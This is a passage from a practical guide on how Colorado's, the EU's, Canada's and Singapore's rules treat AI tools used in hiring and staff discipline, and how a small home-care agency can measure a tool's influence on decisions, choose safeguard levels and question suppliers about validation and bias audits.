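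The Act replaces the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which never took effect. That law covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. In *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner stresses that the new Act has no general exception for human review. The firm adds that the output will be more than trivial in most situations, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

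Colorado's definition of a deployer includes any person doing business in the state who uses a covered tool, with no minimum headcount or revenue. But Mondaq (2026) notes that organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, are generally exempt. A home-care agency is probably covered by HIPAA if it bills health insurers electronically, but may not be if all its clients pay privately. The agency should ask a lawyer whether HIPAA covers it before doing any other work on the Act.

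#### The two standards proposed in August 2026

Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on what "de minimis" means. The Colorado Department of Law offered two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to comment on them.

Under Standard 1, an output was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so it could be more than de minimis even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output was de minimis if it wasn't a substantial factor. The deployer could support this by showing that other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

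Under both standards, the state would presume material influence if the output was about the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision was consistent with it. The standards differed in how a deployer could rebut this presumption.

A Colorado landlord might read an applicant's references and bank statements, see that a screening tool has scored her 41 out of 100, and turn her down. Under Standard 1, he could rebut the presumption by showing that he wrote down his decision before he saw the score, or that some other documented rule he applies to everyone settled the matter. Reading the references wouldn't be enough unless he could show that his judgement was independent of the score.

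He would have had an easier time under Standard 2, because he could show that he analysed substantial other information, that it was consistent with a refusal, and that he had the authority and understanding to decide for himself. These conditions closely resemble California's.

Standard 2 had a serious weakness as a test of influence. If the applicant's references were mediocre but the landlord would have accepted her with a score of 75, the score decided the matter even though the references were consistent with a refusal. Standard 1 was stricter, and its best evidence, a judgement the landlord recorded before seeing the output, comes much closer to showing what he or she would have done without the tool. Another argument against Standard 2 was that it would have brought back the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature had just dropped.

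#### What Colorado adopted

The Department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Mondaq reports that the draft would also take into account whether a firm's internal materials tell staff to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the tool processes data that the decision-maker couldn't reasonably review. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A tool that scores candidates for promotion would trigger the presumption even if the manager interviewed everyone and read their files. A tool that sorts applicants from strongest to weakest without giving them numbers would also trigger it.

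The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the main passages in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. The state presumes material influence when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the rules similarly in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). Its list of ways to influence a decision also includes filtering or narrowing the information that the decision-maker considers, and making the decision without meaningful human involvement.

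To rebut the presumption, Staney reports, an employer can offer evidence that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and subject knowledge to carry out that review; or
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The list doesn't make clear how much of this evidence an employer needs. Most of the list resembles Standard 2, but the condition about time is an important addition, because a manager with full authority and 20 years of experience might still spend only ten seconds on each file.

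In one of the adopted examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips, which warns that saying a human made the final decision isn't enough to rebut the presumption.

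The presumption determines only whether the Act covers the decision. An employer that fails to rebut it must give the notices, explanations and opportunities for review that the Act requires, and breaks the law only if it doesn't. Failing to rebut the presumption doesn't mean that the employer discriminated against anyone by using the tool.

### The dispute over Colorado's threshold

Business groups wanted a higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that "non-de minimis factor" sets a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace". It warned that the vague wording could discourage innovation, disrupt ordinary employment practices and leave companies with different rules in each state.

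The US Chamber of Commerce also asked the Department to narrow the presumption to match the wording of the Act. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the Chamber's position and also objects to the timetable. The Department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind the Attorney General later and leaves unclear which violations would qualify. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of any duties, but the rules came 43 days before the Act's start date.

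By contrast, the American privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the speakers disagreed most clearly about cases in which the tool and an independent human reach the same result. Some wanted the test to depend on whether the human had relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption.

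The critics are right that a decision matching a tool's output is poor evidence that the tool influenced it. A rule that treats every matching decision as influenced will cover many decisions that the tool didn't change.

However, someone has to bear the burden of proof when nobody knows what would have happened without the tool. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the manager read her file before or after seeing the score, but the manager knows and can easily keep a record. This is a strong argument for presuming that the tool influenced the decision unless the deployer proves otherwise, even though the presumption will sometimes be wrong.

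A higher threshold would also encourage token review. If any human involvement took a tool outside the law, the easiest way to comply would be to have a busy employee approve its output with little scrutiny. Colorado's presumption gives firms a reason to have people form their own view first. But the presumption could also lead a small firm to drop a useful tool to avoid the record-keeping, and Crenshaw complains that the Department published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs.

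### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may delay or stop the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask a federal court to block the Act. If the period runs from 19 November, it ends on 17 December. Under an order in the case, the Attorney General can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The law firm notes that xAI might not file the motion.

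After the rules were adopted, the Attorney General still had to issue an opinion on them and file both documents with the Secretary of State. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

Because the order suspends enforcement but leaves the Act's start date of 1 January 2027 in place, firms in Colorado should prepare as though the Act will apply. They must keep records for at least three years after each decision, so records from January 2027 may still matter long after the court has ruled.

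A small firm that makes an honest mistake has some protection, because only the Attorney General can enforce the Act and people can't sue under it. According to Barnes & Thornburg, until the end of 2030 the Attorney General must generally give a business notice of an alleged violation and 60 days to fix it before seeking penalties.

The October draft treated an employer as the deployer even if a staffing agency used its own tool to draw up the shortlist the employer chose from. The employer could pay the agency to help with notices and records, but would still be responsible for them.

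### The EU AI Act's exemption for low influence

The EU AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring workers' performance and assessing people's creditworthiness. A system on the list is treated as high-risk unless the supplier shows that an exemption applies.

Article 6(3) provides that exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with examples from recruitment and staff management:

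- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, for instance by tidying the language of a written appraisal.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that tells a manager she has been marking night staff more harshly than day staff might qualify.
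- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating the files.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Under EU law, profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Tools A and B do this, so they would be high-risk in the EU even if the manager checked their output carefully.

Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system's high-risk status. This follows from the Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems along with other things, such as documentation and accuracy. If oversight also removed the high-risk status, a supplier could meet that one requirement and avoid the rest. Draft guidelines often change, so a supplier should look for the final version before using the exemption.

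The EU and Colorado therefore treat a careful manager differently, even though both laws refer to material influence. In Colorado, evidence that she reviewed each of Tool B's flags independently could take her decisions outside the Act. In the EU, the same evidence would show that she was doing what the law requires of a deployer, but Tool B would still be high-risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Small deployers get no general exemption, but the Act reduces the maximum fines for small and medium-sized companies and lets small suppliers use simpler technical documentation.

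### The agency's tools in California and Colorado

In the first hypothetical case, the agency is in California and, unrealistically, large enough for the privacy regulations to apply. In the second, it is in Colorado and has no exemption under HIPAA.

Tool A would come under both laws. In California, it replaces human decision-making for the 270 applicants whose files the manager never opens. For the 20 she reads about and rejects, she probably meets the conditions for human involvement if she understands the ranking and considers the whole application.

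The ranking also decides which applications she sees, so in Colorado she has no review of the 270 to offer as evidence. The presumption covers the other 20 too, because she saw their places in the ranking, but she may be able to rebut it for them if she has kept notes. Without notes, she should assume that all 290 unsuccessful applicants are entitled to an explanation.

If she spent 13.5 hours a year reading the remaining applications, Tool A would probably fall outside California's regulations. In Colorado it would still trigger the presumption if she could see the ranking. She would then have to show that three minutes per application was enough time, which is plausible for a short form but less plausible for a long CV. If she switched the ranking off, neither law would apply.

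Whether the law covers Tool B depends more on how she uses it. Under California's test, the decisions count as the tool's if she signs warnings without investigating, but not if she talks to the carer and checks the reasons for each absence. In Colorado, the flag triggers the presumption, and a dated note of her conversation with the carer would be her best evidence against it.

It is also unclear whether a warning counts as a consequential decision in Colorado. The Act covers decisions relating to a person's access to employment, selection for it or pay. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but a first warning that changes neither the carer's job nor her pay might not. The National Law Review lists disciplinary actions among the decisions that California covers. The agency would be wise to treat warnings as covered in both states, because a first warning may later help to justify a dismissal.

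Neither law covers Tool C while the manager uses it to write to people she has already chosen. Colorado expressly excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. That exclusion is generous, because a summary that leaves out an important fact can keep an applicant from getting the job.

The exclusion has limits. Both August standards treated any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion by a tool as an inference that could trigger the presumption. On that reading, "worked in two care homes" is a summary, but "has limited experience" is an inference. If the manager asks Tool C to pick the best five of twenty CVs, the exclusion no longer applies. She would have to give the other fifteen applicants the same notice and explanation as the people Tool A screens out.

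## Measuring a tool's influence and choosing the level of safeguards

Most of the laws above depend on a tool's influence, but none of them includes a method for measuring it. A small firm can measure it with a list of its tools, some past cases and someone to hide the tool's output until the manager has decided. The measured influence and the stakes together determine the level of safeguards. The firm applies that level even if no law applies, and does more if a law requires more.

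### Listing the tools

Owners have a better chance of finding the AI tools they use if they start from decisions rather than software. An owner who lists her firm's AI tools will miss a ranking feature she doesn't know is switched on. She is more likely to find it if she takes the last few hires, rejections and warnings and asks what was on the screen each time.

She also needs to ask staff about the chatbots they use on their own initiative, and to promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. "When did you last paste something about an applicant or a colleague into a chatbot, and what did you do with the answer?" is a better question than "Do you use AI?", which is too vague.

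Canada has a useful rule for deciding what belongs on the list. Its federal departments must follow a directive on automated decision-making, and the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains which systems the directive covers. A system counts if it makes or supports a decision about someone at any point in the process, even if an officer has the final say. Examples include scores, summaries of a client's information, tools that screen CVs, and chatbots that officers use to recommend a course of action. Pilots also count if their outputs affect real people.

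The Canadian government leaves out clerical steps, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every field, and rules that come directly from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. It also leaves out spam filters, but a small firm that takes applications by email should list its filter, because blocking an application has the same effect as rejecting the applicant.

Suppose the agency's manager finds a use of Tool C that nobody had mentioned. When Tool B flags a carer, the office assistant pastes the carer's written explanation into the chatbot and gives the manager a three-line summary. This use needs its own entry, separate from the one for interview invitations. AI Forum New Zealand recommends setting oversight for each system, even when two systems are technically similar, because their actual use and potential impact may differ. The same reasoning applies to two uses of one chatbot.

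### Tracing each output to an outcome

For each use, the manager writes down who sees the output, what it affects and what happens to the person it is about if nobody takes further action.

A tool may influence the outcome well before the final decision. *When is a decision automated?* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Officers gave applicants more or less scrutiny depending on their level. Measuring the tool's influence would have to include how closely officers examined each file as well as who got a visa.

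The agency's list looks like this:

| Use | Output | Outcome it affects | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, choosing whom the manager reads | Place among 300 applicants | Whether anyone considers the applicant | Applicants 31 to 300 drop out |
| Tool A, ordering the top 30 | Place from 1 to 30 | Which of the 30 get jobs | Nobody gets hired |
| Tool B | Flag on an attendance record | Whether the carer gets a warning | No warning goes out |
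| Tool C, invitations | Draft letter | What a chosen applicant reads | No letter goes out |
| Tool C, summaries | Three lines about the carer's explanation | Whether the manager accepts the explanation | No warning goes out |

### Why Tool A needs two measurements

Tool A has two rows because a single figure for the whole hiring process would be misleading. The manager chose everyone she hired, but the tool alone determined the outcome for the 270 applicants she never read about.

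No experiment is needed to measure Tool A's influence on whether anyone considers a carer. If the tool ranks her 140th, the chance that the manager reads her application is zero, and if it ranks her 14th, the chance is 100%. The influence is therefore 100 percentage points.

Its influence on whether she gets a job is smaller. The manager hires 10 of the 30 people she reads about, so moving into the top 30 raises an average applicant's chance from zero to about one in three, an influence of about 33 percentage points. If the agency had only one post to fill, the same ranking would have an influence of about 3 points, because only one of the 30 would be hired. A firm that measured only the final outcome could conclude that its filter hardly matters, when the figure is low because the job is hard to get.

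The measure of influence should describe the step at which the tool acts, because most people's applications end there. The 3-point figure correctly reflects that each excluded person loses only a small chance of a job, but that belongs in the estimate of the stakes.

### The switch rate

When a person reviews each case, the firm has to find out how much the tool's output influences her decision. The simplest way is to have her decide, show her the output, and let her decide again. The switch rate is the share of her initial disagreements with the tool in which she changes her decision to match its output.

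To measure Tool B's influence, the office assistant could take 40 old attendance records, half of which the tool had flagged, and remove the names and the flags. The manager decides which records deserve a warning. She then sees which ones Tool B flagged and decides again. Suppose she disagreed with the tool on 15 records at first, then changed her decision to match the tool's on 9 of them. The switch rate is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%.

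That average can hide a difference between the two directions. Suppose that on 10 of the 15 records, the manager saw no need for a warning but Tool B flagged the record, and she switched on 8 of them. On the other 5, she would have given a warning but the tool didn't flag the record, and she switched on only 1. The switch rate is 80% towards a warning and 20% away from one. The agency should use the 80%, because that is the direction in which a mistake by the tool hurts a carer.

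She and the tool agreed on the other 25 records, so nobody knows what she would have done if the tool had disagreed. If they were all clear cases in which no flag would have changed her decision, Tool B's influence was 9 out of 40 records, or about 23%. If she would have given way as often on those records as on the rest, it was 60%.

There are other reasons to treat the switch rate as a rough figure:

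- With 8 switches in 10 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. If the range covers two bands in the table below, the firm should use the higher one.
- People tend to stick to a decision they have just written down. On an ordinary day the manager sees the flag first, so its influence is probably greater than in the test.
- She knows it is a test, and in a firm of 25 people she will recognise some of the records without the names.
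- A switch isn't necessarily a mistake. If Tool B had spotted absences that she overlooked, she was right to change her mind.

A larger firm can avoid some of these problems by hiding the output at random in real cases. Suppose it shows managers the flag in 50 flagged cases and hides it in another 50, and they issue 40 warnings in the first group and 20 in the second. Seeing the flag raised the chance of a warning from 40% to 80%. This method doesn't require managers to decide before seeing the flag. The agency, with only 40 flags a year, would need a long time to get a clear result.

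Some decisions are too rare for the agency to measure the tool's influence on them. If it dismisses one person every two years, it can't calculate a meaningful rate, but it can still look at the conditions under which the manager decides. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A manager who does well on all of these is more likely to think for herself, but this doesn't show that she did, so the agency should still treat the influence as high.

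### Weight of advice

The switch rate suits yes-or-no decisions. For scores and amounts, such as a credit limit or a rating out of 100, researchers who study how people take advice often use a measure called the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)**

Suppose the manager rates the seriousness of a carer's attendance record at 40 out of 100. Tool B's score is 80, and after seeing it she raises her rating to 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40), or 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way towards the tool's score. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

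The measure doesn't work well when her starting number is close to the tool's. If she begins at exactly 80, the formula divides by zero. If she begins at 78 and ends at 84, the weight is 3, which makes no sense as a measure of trust. It is best to leave out cases where the gap is only a few points.

The average weight a manager gives the tool's score can also mislead. A manager who adopts the score in half of the cases and ignores it in the rest has an average weight of 0.5, and so does one who always chooses the midpoint between the score and their own judgment. The first manager is much more exposed to the tool's worst errors.

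The weight of advice also measures a change of opinion, which may not change the decision. If the agency issues warnings at 60 or above, the manager's move from 40 to 70 means the carer gets a warning, but if the cut-off is 75, she doesn't. If the manager had started at 58, a weight of only 0.1 would have moved the manager's score past 60. A firm that has a cut-off should count how often the output moves a manager's judgement across it.

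### The override rate

The override rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer decides against. A firm can easily calculate it from its ordinary records, but it is the weakest of the three measures of influence.

Suppose the manager overrides 2 of Tool B's 40 flags, or 5%. The tool may have been wrong about two carers, and she caught both mistakes. Or it may have been wrong about twelve, and she signed nearly everything, happened to notice two mistakes and gave ten carers undeserved warnings. The override rate is 5% either way, so a business can't use it to tell a good tool from a passive reviewer.

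A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since the tool may be poor or the reviewer may be stubborn or unfair. The manager has no overrides for Tool A's 270 unread applicants because she never sees them.

Overrides are still worth recording. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would have departments document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to find and correct problems. Records can also reveal changes over time. If the manager overrode 8 of the first 20 flags this year and none of the next 20, the tool, the cases or the manager has changed, and the agency should find out which.

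### From influence and stakes to a level

The table below multiplies influence by the loss from a wrong decision, as in the formula for expected harm. It uses 10%, 40% and 80% as typical values for low, medium and high influence, and one, five and 20 weeks' pay as typical losses. Each number in brackets is the expected loss, in weeks' pay, from one wrong output. The level of safeguards is basic below one week, standard from one to five weeks, and strict above five.

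| Influence | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: under 20% | Basic (0.1) | Basic (0.5) | Standard (2) |
| Medium: 20% to 60% | Basic (0.4) | Standard (2) | Strict (8) |
| High: over 60%, or not measured | Basic (0.8) | Standard (4) | Strict (16) |

Some losses, such as the loss of a home or a good reputation, are hard to measure in pay. A firm can judge these by how long they last and how hard they are to reverse. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) requires departments to state whether a decision's effects are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and whether they will be brief, last for months or years, or be permanent. A firm could call the stakes low if the effects are brief and easy to undo, medium if they last for months, and high if they last for years or are hard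 to reverse.

Another firm might reasonably choose different cut-offs, but it should choose them before it measures anything. Otherwise it will be tempted to set a cut-off just above its own result.

The table leaves out the tool's error rate because a firm usually doesn't know it before testing. It also leaves out the number of cases, though a firm whose tool affects very many people has good reason to go up a level.

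Each level then requires the following:

| Level | Human review | Testing | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Someone checks outputs from time to time, and anyone affected can reach a person | Try about ten cases before first use | An entry on the list, a person responsible and a yearly check that the use hasn't changed |
| Standard | Before any adverse decision takes effect, a person with the power to change it examines the original information | Run a reference set before first use and after major updates | Also record outputs, decisions and overrides, and measure influence every year |
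| Strict | A person records an independent judgement before seeing the output, and nobody loses out unread unless the firm also reviews a sample of those people | Also compare selection rates between groups, and ask for the supplier's test results | Also get the owner's written approval, measure influence every six months, set conditions for stopping and have a second person check the overall pattern |

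Even the basic level of safeguards needs a named person to oversee the tool. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight doesn't happen by itself and that organisations have to assign people to it. In a small firm this may take one line on the list, but without it everyone can assume somebody else is watching.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's scheme binds federal departments but not private firms. The questionnaire is public, however, so a small firm could use it to find questions it has forgotten to ask.

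The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* consists of 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the level. The main differences between the levels are:

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Outside review by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0% to 25% | System may decide alone | None |
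| II: moderate | 26% to 50% | System may decide alone | At least one expert |
| III: high | 51% to 75% | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV: very high | 76% to 100% | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts |

The last two columns come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The amendments proposed in 2024 kept the same pattern. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments took effect on 24 June 2025, so a department should check the adopted wording before relying on these details.

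Departments that score at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk can take 15% off their risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum and is at Level III. The reduction brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

Influence plays a small part in this scheme. Departments say whether the system will make the decision or only contribute to it, and they describe its role, but they don't have to measure how much it changes officers' decisions. Under that question, Tool A would count as partial automation because a manager does the hiring, and so would a ranking that nobody looks at. A separate question about the impact on people "wrongfully included or overlooked" would capture some of the difference between the two. The proposed wording for Levels III and IV would also require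 humans to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy, which the agency doesn't do for 270 people.

Sorting a queue shows why influence needs more attention. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a federal tool that prioritises workload put it at Level I, with no requirement for staff training or special approval. That may be right if officers eventually get through every file, because the order then affects only how long people wait. Tool A also sorts a queue, but the manager stops at 30, so the order affects who gets reviewed at all.

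The Canadian government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Departments have to complete the assessment again before the system goes into use, when they should know more. Copying the lowest-score rule would be a mistake for a small firm, because the firm could get a lower score by not finding out the answer. In the table for the agency, unmeasured influence counts as high.

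### Singapore's severity and probability of harm

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) wrote a simpler scheme for companies. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) bases the level of human involvement on the severity and probability of harm. At the lowest level, "human-out-of-the-loop", the AI makes the final decision. With a "human-over-the-loop", a person supervises the AI and can take over when something unexpected happens, as a driver does with satellite navigation.

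The worked example is a system that recommends products to customers. PDPC considers the severity low because customers can turn down a bad recommendation, and concludes that the company could leave humans out of the loop. That reasoning depends on the person who could be harmed being able to refuse the output. In decisions about people, someone else usually has that power. An applicant, for example, can't ignore Tool A's ranking of her.

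Probability of harm also differs from influence, because it combines how often the tool is wrong with how often its mistakes get through. In the earlier example, 90% of Tool A's errors got through, but only about 7% of applicants were harmed. A firm might call that a low probability, even though the tool decided almost every case. A firm can also measure influence before it knows the tool's error rate, which it would need to estimate the probability of harm. Suppliers' claims about error rates are hard to check before testing.

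The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (January 2020) lets companies also consider the nature and reversibility of the harm and whether human involvement is feasible. Feasibility is a fair concern for a small firm, but it can become an excuse. If the agency has no time to read 270 applications, that is a reason to change how it uses Tool A, because the rejections are no less serious.

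Singapore has since added a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) reports that the first step is to assess the risks and limit what the agents may do. The agency would have to consider those risks and limits if Tool C's supplier offered to let the chatbot send emails itself, because the manager would no longer approve the invitations before they went out.

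### The agency's levels

With the measurements above, the manager can place each use in the table.

| Use | Influence | Stakes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, choosing whom she reads | 100% | High | Strict |
| Tool A, ordering the top 30 | Not measured, so high | High | Strict |
| Tool B, first warning | 80% | Medium | Standard |
| Tool B, warning that could lead to dismissal | 80% | High | Strict |
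| Tool C, invitations | High | Low | Basic |
| Tool C, summaries | Not measured, so high | Same as the warning | Standard or strict |

The level for Tool A in the first row stays strict even if an unread applicant is counted as losing only a chance of a job. With the tool's 33-point influence on getting hired, and the job valued at 20 weeks' pay, the expected loss from one wrong output is 6.7 weeks' pay, which is still above the five-week threshold.

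Tool B has two levels because the same flag can lead to different outcomes. It might lead to a first warning that affects a carer with a clean record for some months, or it might cost a carer who is already on a final warning her job. The manager has to check the carer's disciplinary record before opening the case.

Tool C has a strong influence on what the invitations say, because the manager often sends its drafts almost unchanged. But the manager has already chosen the applicant, and if the letter gives the wrong time, a phone call can usually correct it.

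### Summaries that omit what matters

The switch rate can fail badly with summaries. If the manager bases her first decision on the summary, both of her decisions rest on the same incomplete information, and she may never switch.

She should reverse the order of the test by deciding ten old cases from the summary alone, then reading each carer's full explanation and deciding again. If she changes her mind in three, the summaries would have led to a different decision in 30% of the cases. One of the three might involve the carer who wrote half a page about a hospital appointment and mentioned her jury service in the last line.

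A longer summary from the chatbot might help, but reading the originals is easier to trust. Reading 40 explanations a year at two minutes each would take the manager 80 minutes. That is less work than testing the summaries, so she decides to stop using them.

### Levels that nobody revises

A level is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate. Canada's departments have to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The scope guide gives examples of such changes, including an upgrade to what the system can analyse and a change in the people it affects. Routine maintenance and security patches don't count.

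A small firm also has to watch for changes in its own circumstances. If the agency's applications rose from 300 to 600 and the manager still read 30, the share she never opened would rise from 90% to 95%, even though nobody had changed the software. A new manager, a new kind of job or a second use for an old tool should also prompt another review.

Lowering the level of safeguards can undo the change that justified lowering it. Suppose the manager starts reading all 300 applications before she looks at the ranking, and a new test shows that Tool A's influence has fallen to 15%. The level drops from strict to standard. If she then stops reading the applications first, the influence goes back up. The agency therefore has to record the reading as a condition of the lower level and return to strict if it stops. Canada avoids this problem by not letting the measures that a level requires count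 towards lowering it. That is safer, but it gives a department less reason to make its officers more independent of the tool.

### Uses to redesign or refuse

If a firm can't provide the safeguards that a level requires, it has to reduce the tool's influence or stop using it. For the agency, the clearest candidate is Tool A. The manager has several ways to weaken it:

- She can hide the ranking until she has read the applications and made her own shortlist.
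- She can use the ranking only to decide the order in which she reads, as long as she reads to the end.
- She can use it only to rescue people. After she has made her own selection, the tool suggests ten applicants she turned down, and she reads those again.

In the rescue version, a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of the manager's time. The tool can still do harm, because there are only 10 posts and a rescued applicant may take one from somebody else, but the manager will have read about both of them.

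Hiding the score until later can't fix some uses of a tool. It only delays the harm if the tool scores applicants on something with no plausible connection to the job, or if the manager has no information of her own with which to challenge the score. A firm should also refuse to let a tool dismiss anyone automatically if nobody at the firm has time to examine the case first.

The agency's manager chooses to read every application before she opens the ranking. She keeps Tool A at the strict level until she has measured its influence again under the new arrangement.

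## Testing a tool before it is used on real people

The agency's manager gives applicants some protection from Tool A by reading every application before she opens the ranking, but she still doesn't know whether the ranking is any good. She needs to find out before she lets it change her mind about anyone. The easiest first step is to ask for the supplier's test results, since the supplier can test the tool on far more people than she can.

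### What to ask the supplier

The right-hand column gives the kind of answer that should worry the manager.

| Ask for | A worrying answer about Tool A |
|---|---|
| The intended use | The supplier designed the ranking for office jobs |
| Known limits | It can't read scanned CVs or recognise foreign care certificates |
| Validation for this kind of job and customer | The only study covered nurses at large hospitals |
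| Results by group, with the number of people in each | The figure for men comes from 35 applicants |
| What the supplier hasn't tested | Age, career gaps and the version now on sale |

Suppliers often call their tools "validated", which can mean several things. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, quotes the federal definitions. Criterion-related validity means that data link people's scores to how well they do the job. Content validity means that the tool assesses a representative part of the work, as a road test does for a delivery driver. Construct validity means that the tool measures a trait that matters for the job, such as patience. The manager should ask which of these the supplier means, and for which job. A study of hospital nurses may not apply to home carers, who work alone and drive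 between clients.

Colorado's Act requires suppliers to give deployers some of this information. They must describe the categories of training data, as far as they know them, and the tool's known limitations, including when it shouldn't be used. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on whether suppliers should also have to disclose the tests they ran, with methods and results, or state that they ran none. The manager can ask for this whatever the rules require, preferably before she signs a contract. If the supplier won't answer, she should assume nobody has done the test.

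According to the National Law Review (2026), the Act doesn't require a bias audit or a validation study, though the article suggests considering validation for high-impact tools. Test records matter more in some other states. According to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), workers in Illinois may request records of how an employer selected, validated and monitored a tool, and the law covers even employers with one employee. In California, an employer that cites anti-bias testing in its defense has to show the testing's quality, efficacy, recency and scope, so a three-year-old audit of an earlier version wouldn't help much.

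### Reading a bias audit

The supplier may well reply with a bias audit written for New York City's Local Law 144. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the law requires employers that use automated tools in employment decisions to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates.

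The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 30% of men and 24% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.80. Many readers look only for ratios below 0.80, the threshold in a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

That can be a mistake when the tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail. New York's method then counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score in the sample. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and 75 of each score above the median. The ratio is 1.0, meaning the rates are equal. But if the top 30 contains 20 men and 10 women, a manager who reads only those 30 passes women at half the rate of men. The agency should ask for the ratio at the point where its manager would stop reading.

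The size of each group also matters. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 5,000 people could omit a group of 90. A group of 110 would stay in, but a few results could change its ratio a lot. If 11 of the 110 pass and the top group's pass rate is 13%, the ratio is 0.77, but two more passes would raise it to 0.91.

An audit may also pool data from many employers, none of them similar to the agency. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but doesn't have to cover age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and keep using the tool.

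An employer without an audit may still be using AI. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. State auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were potential breaches in a small sample, so they don't give a citywide rate. Part of the difficulty was that the city had trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

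### Building a reference set

The agency can't use last year's decisions as the right answers, because Tool A influenced them and nobody found out whether applicant number 140 was suitable.

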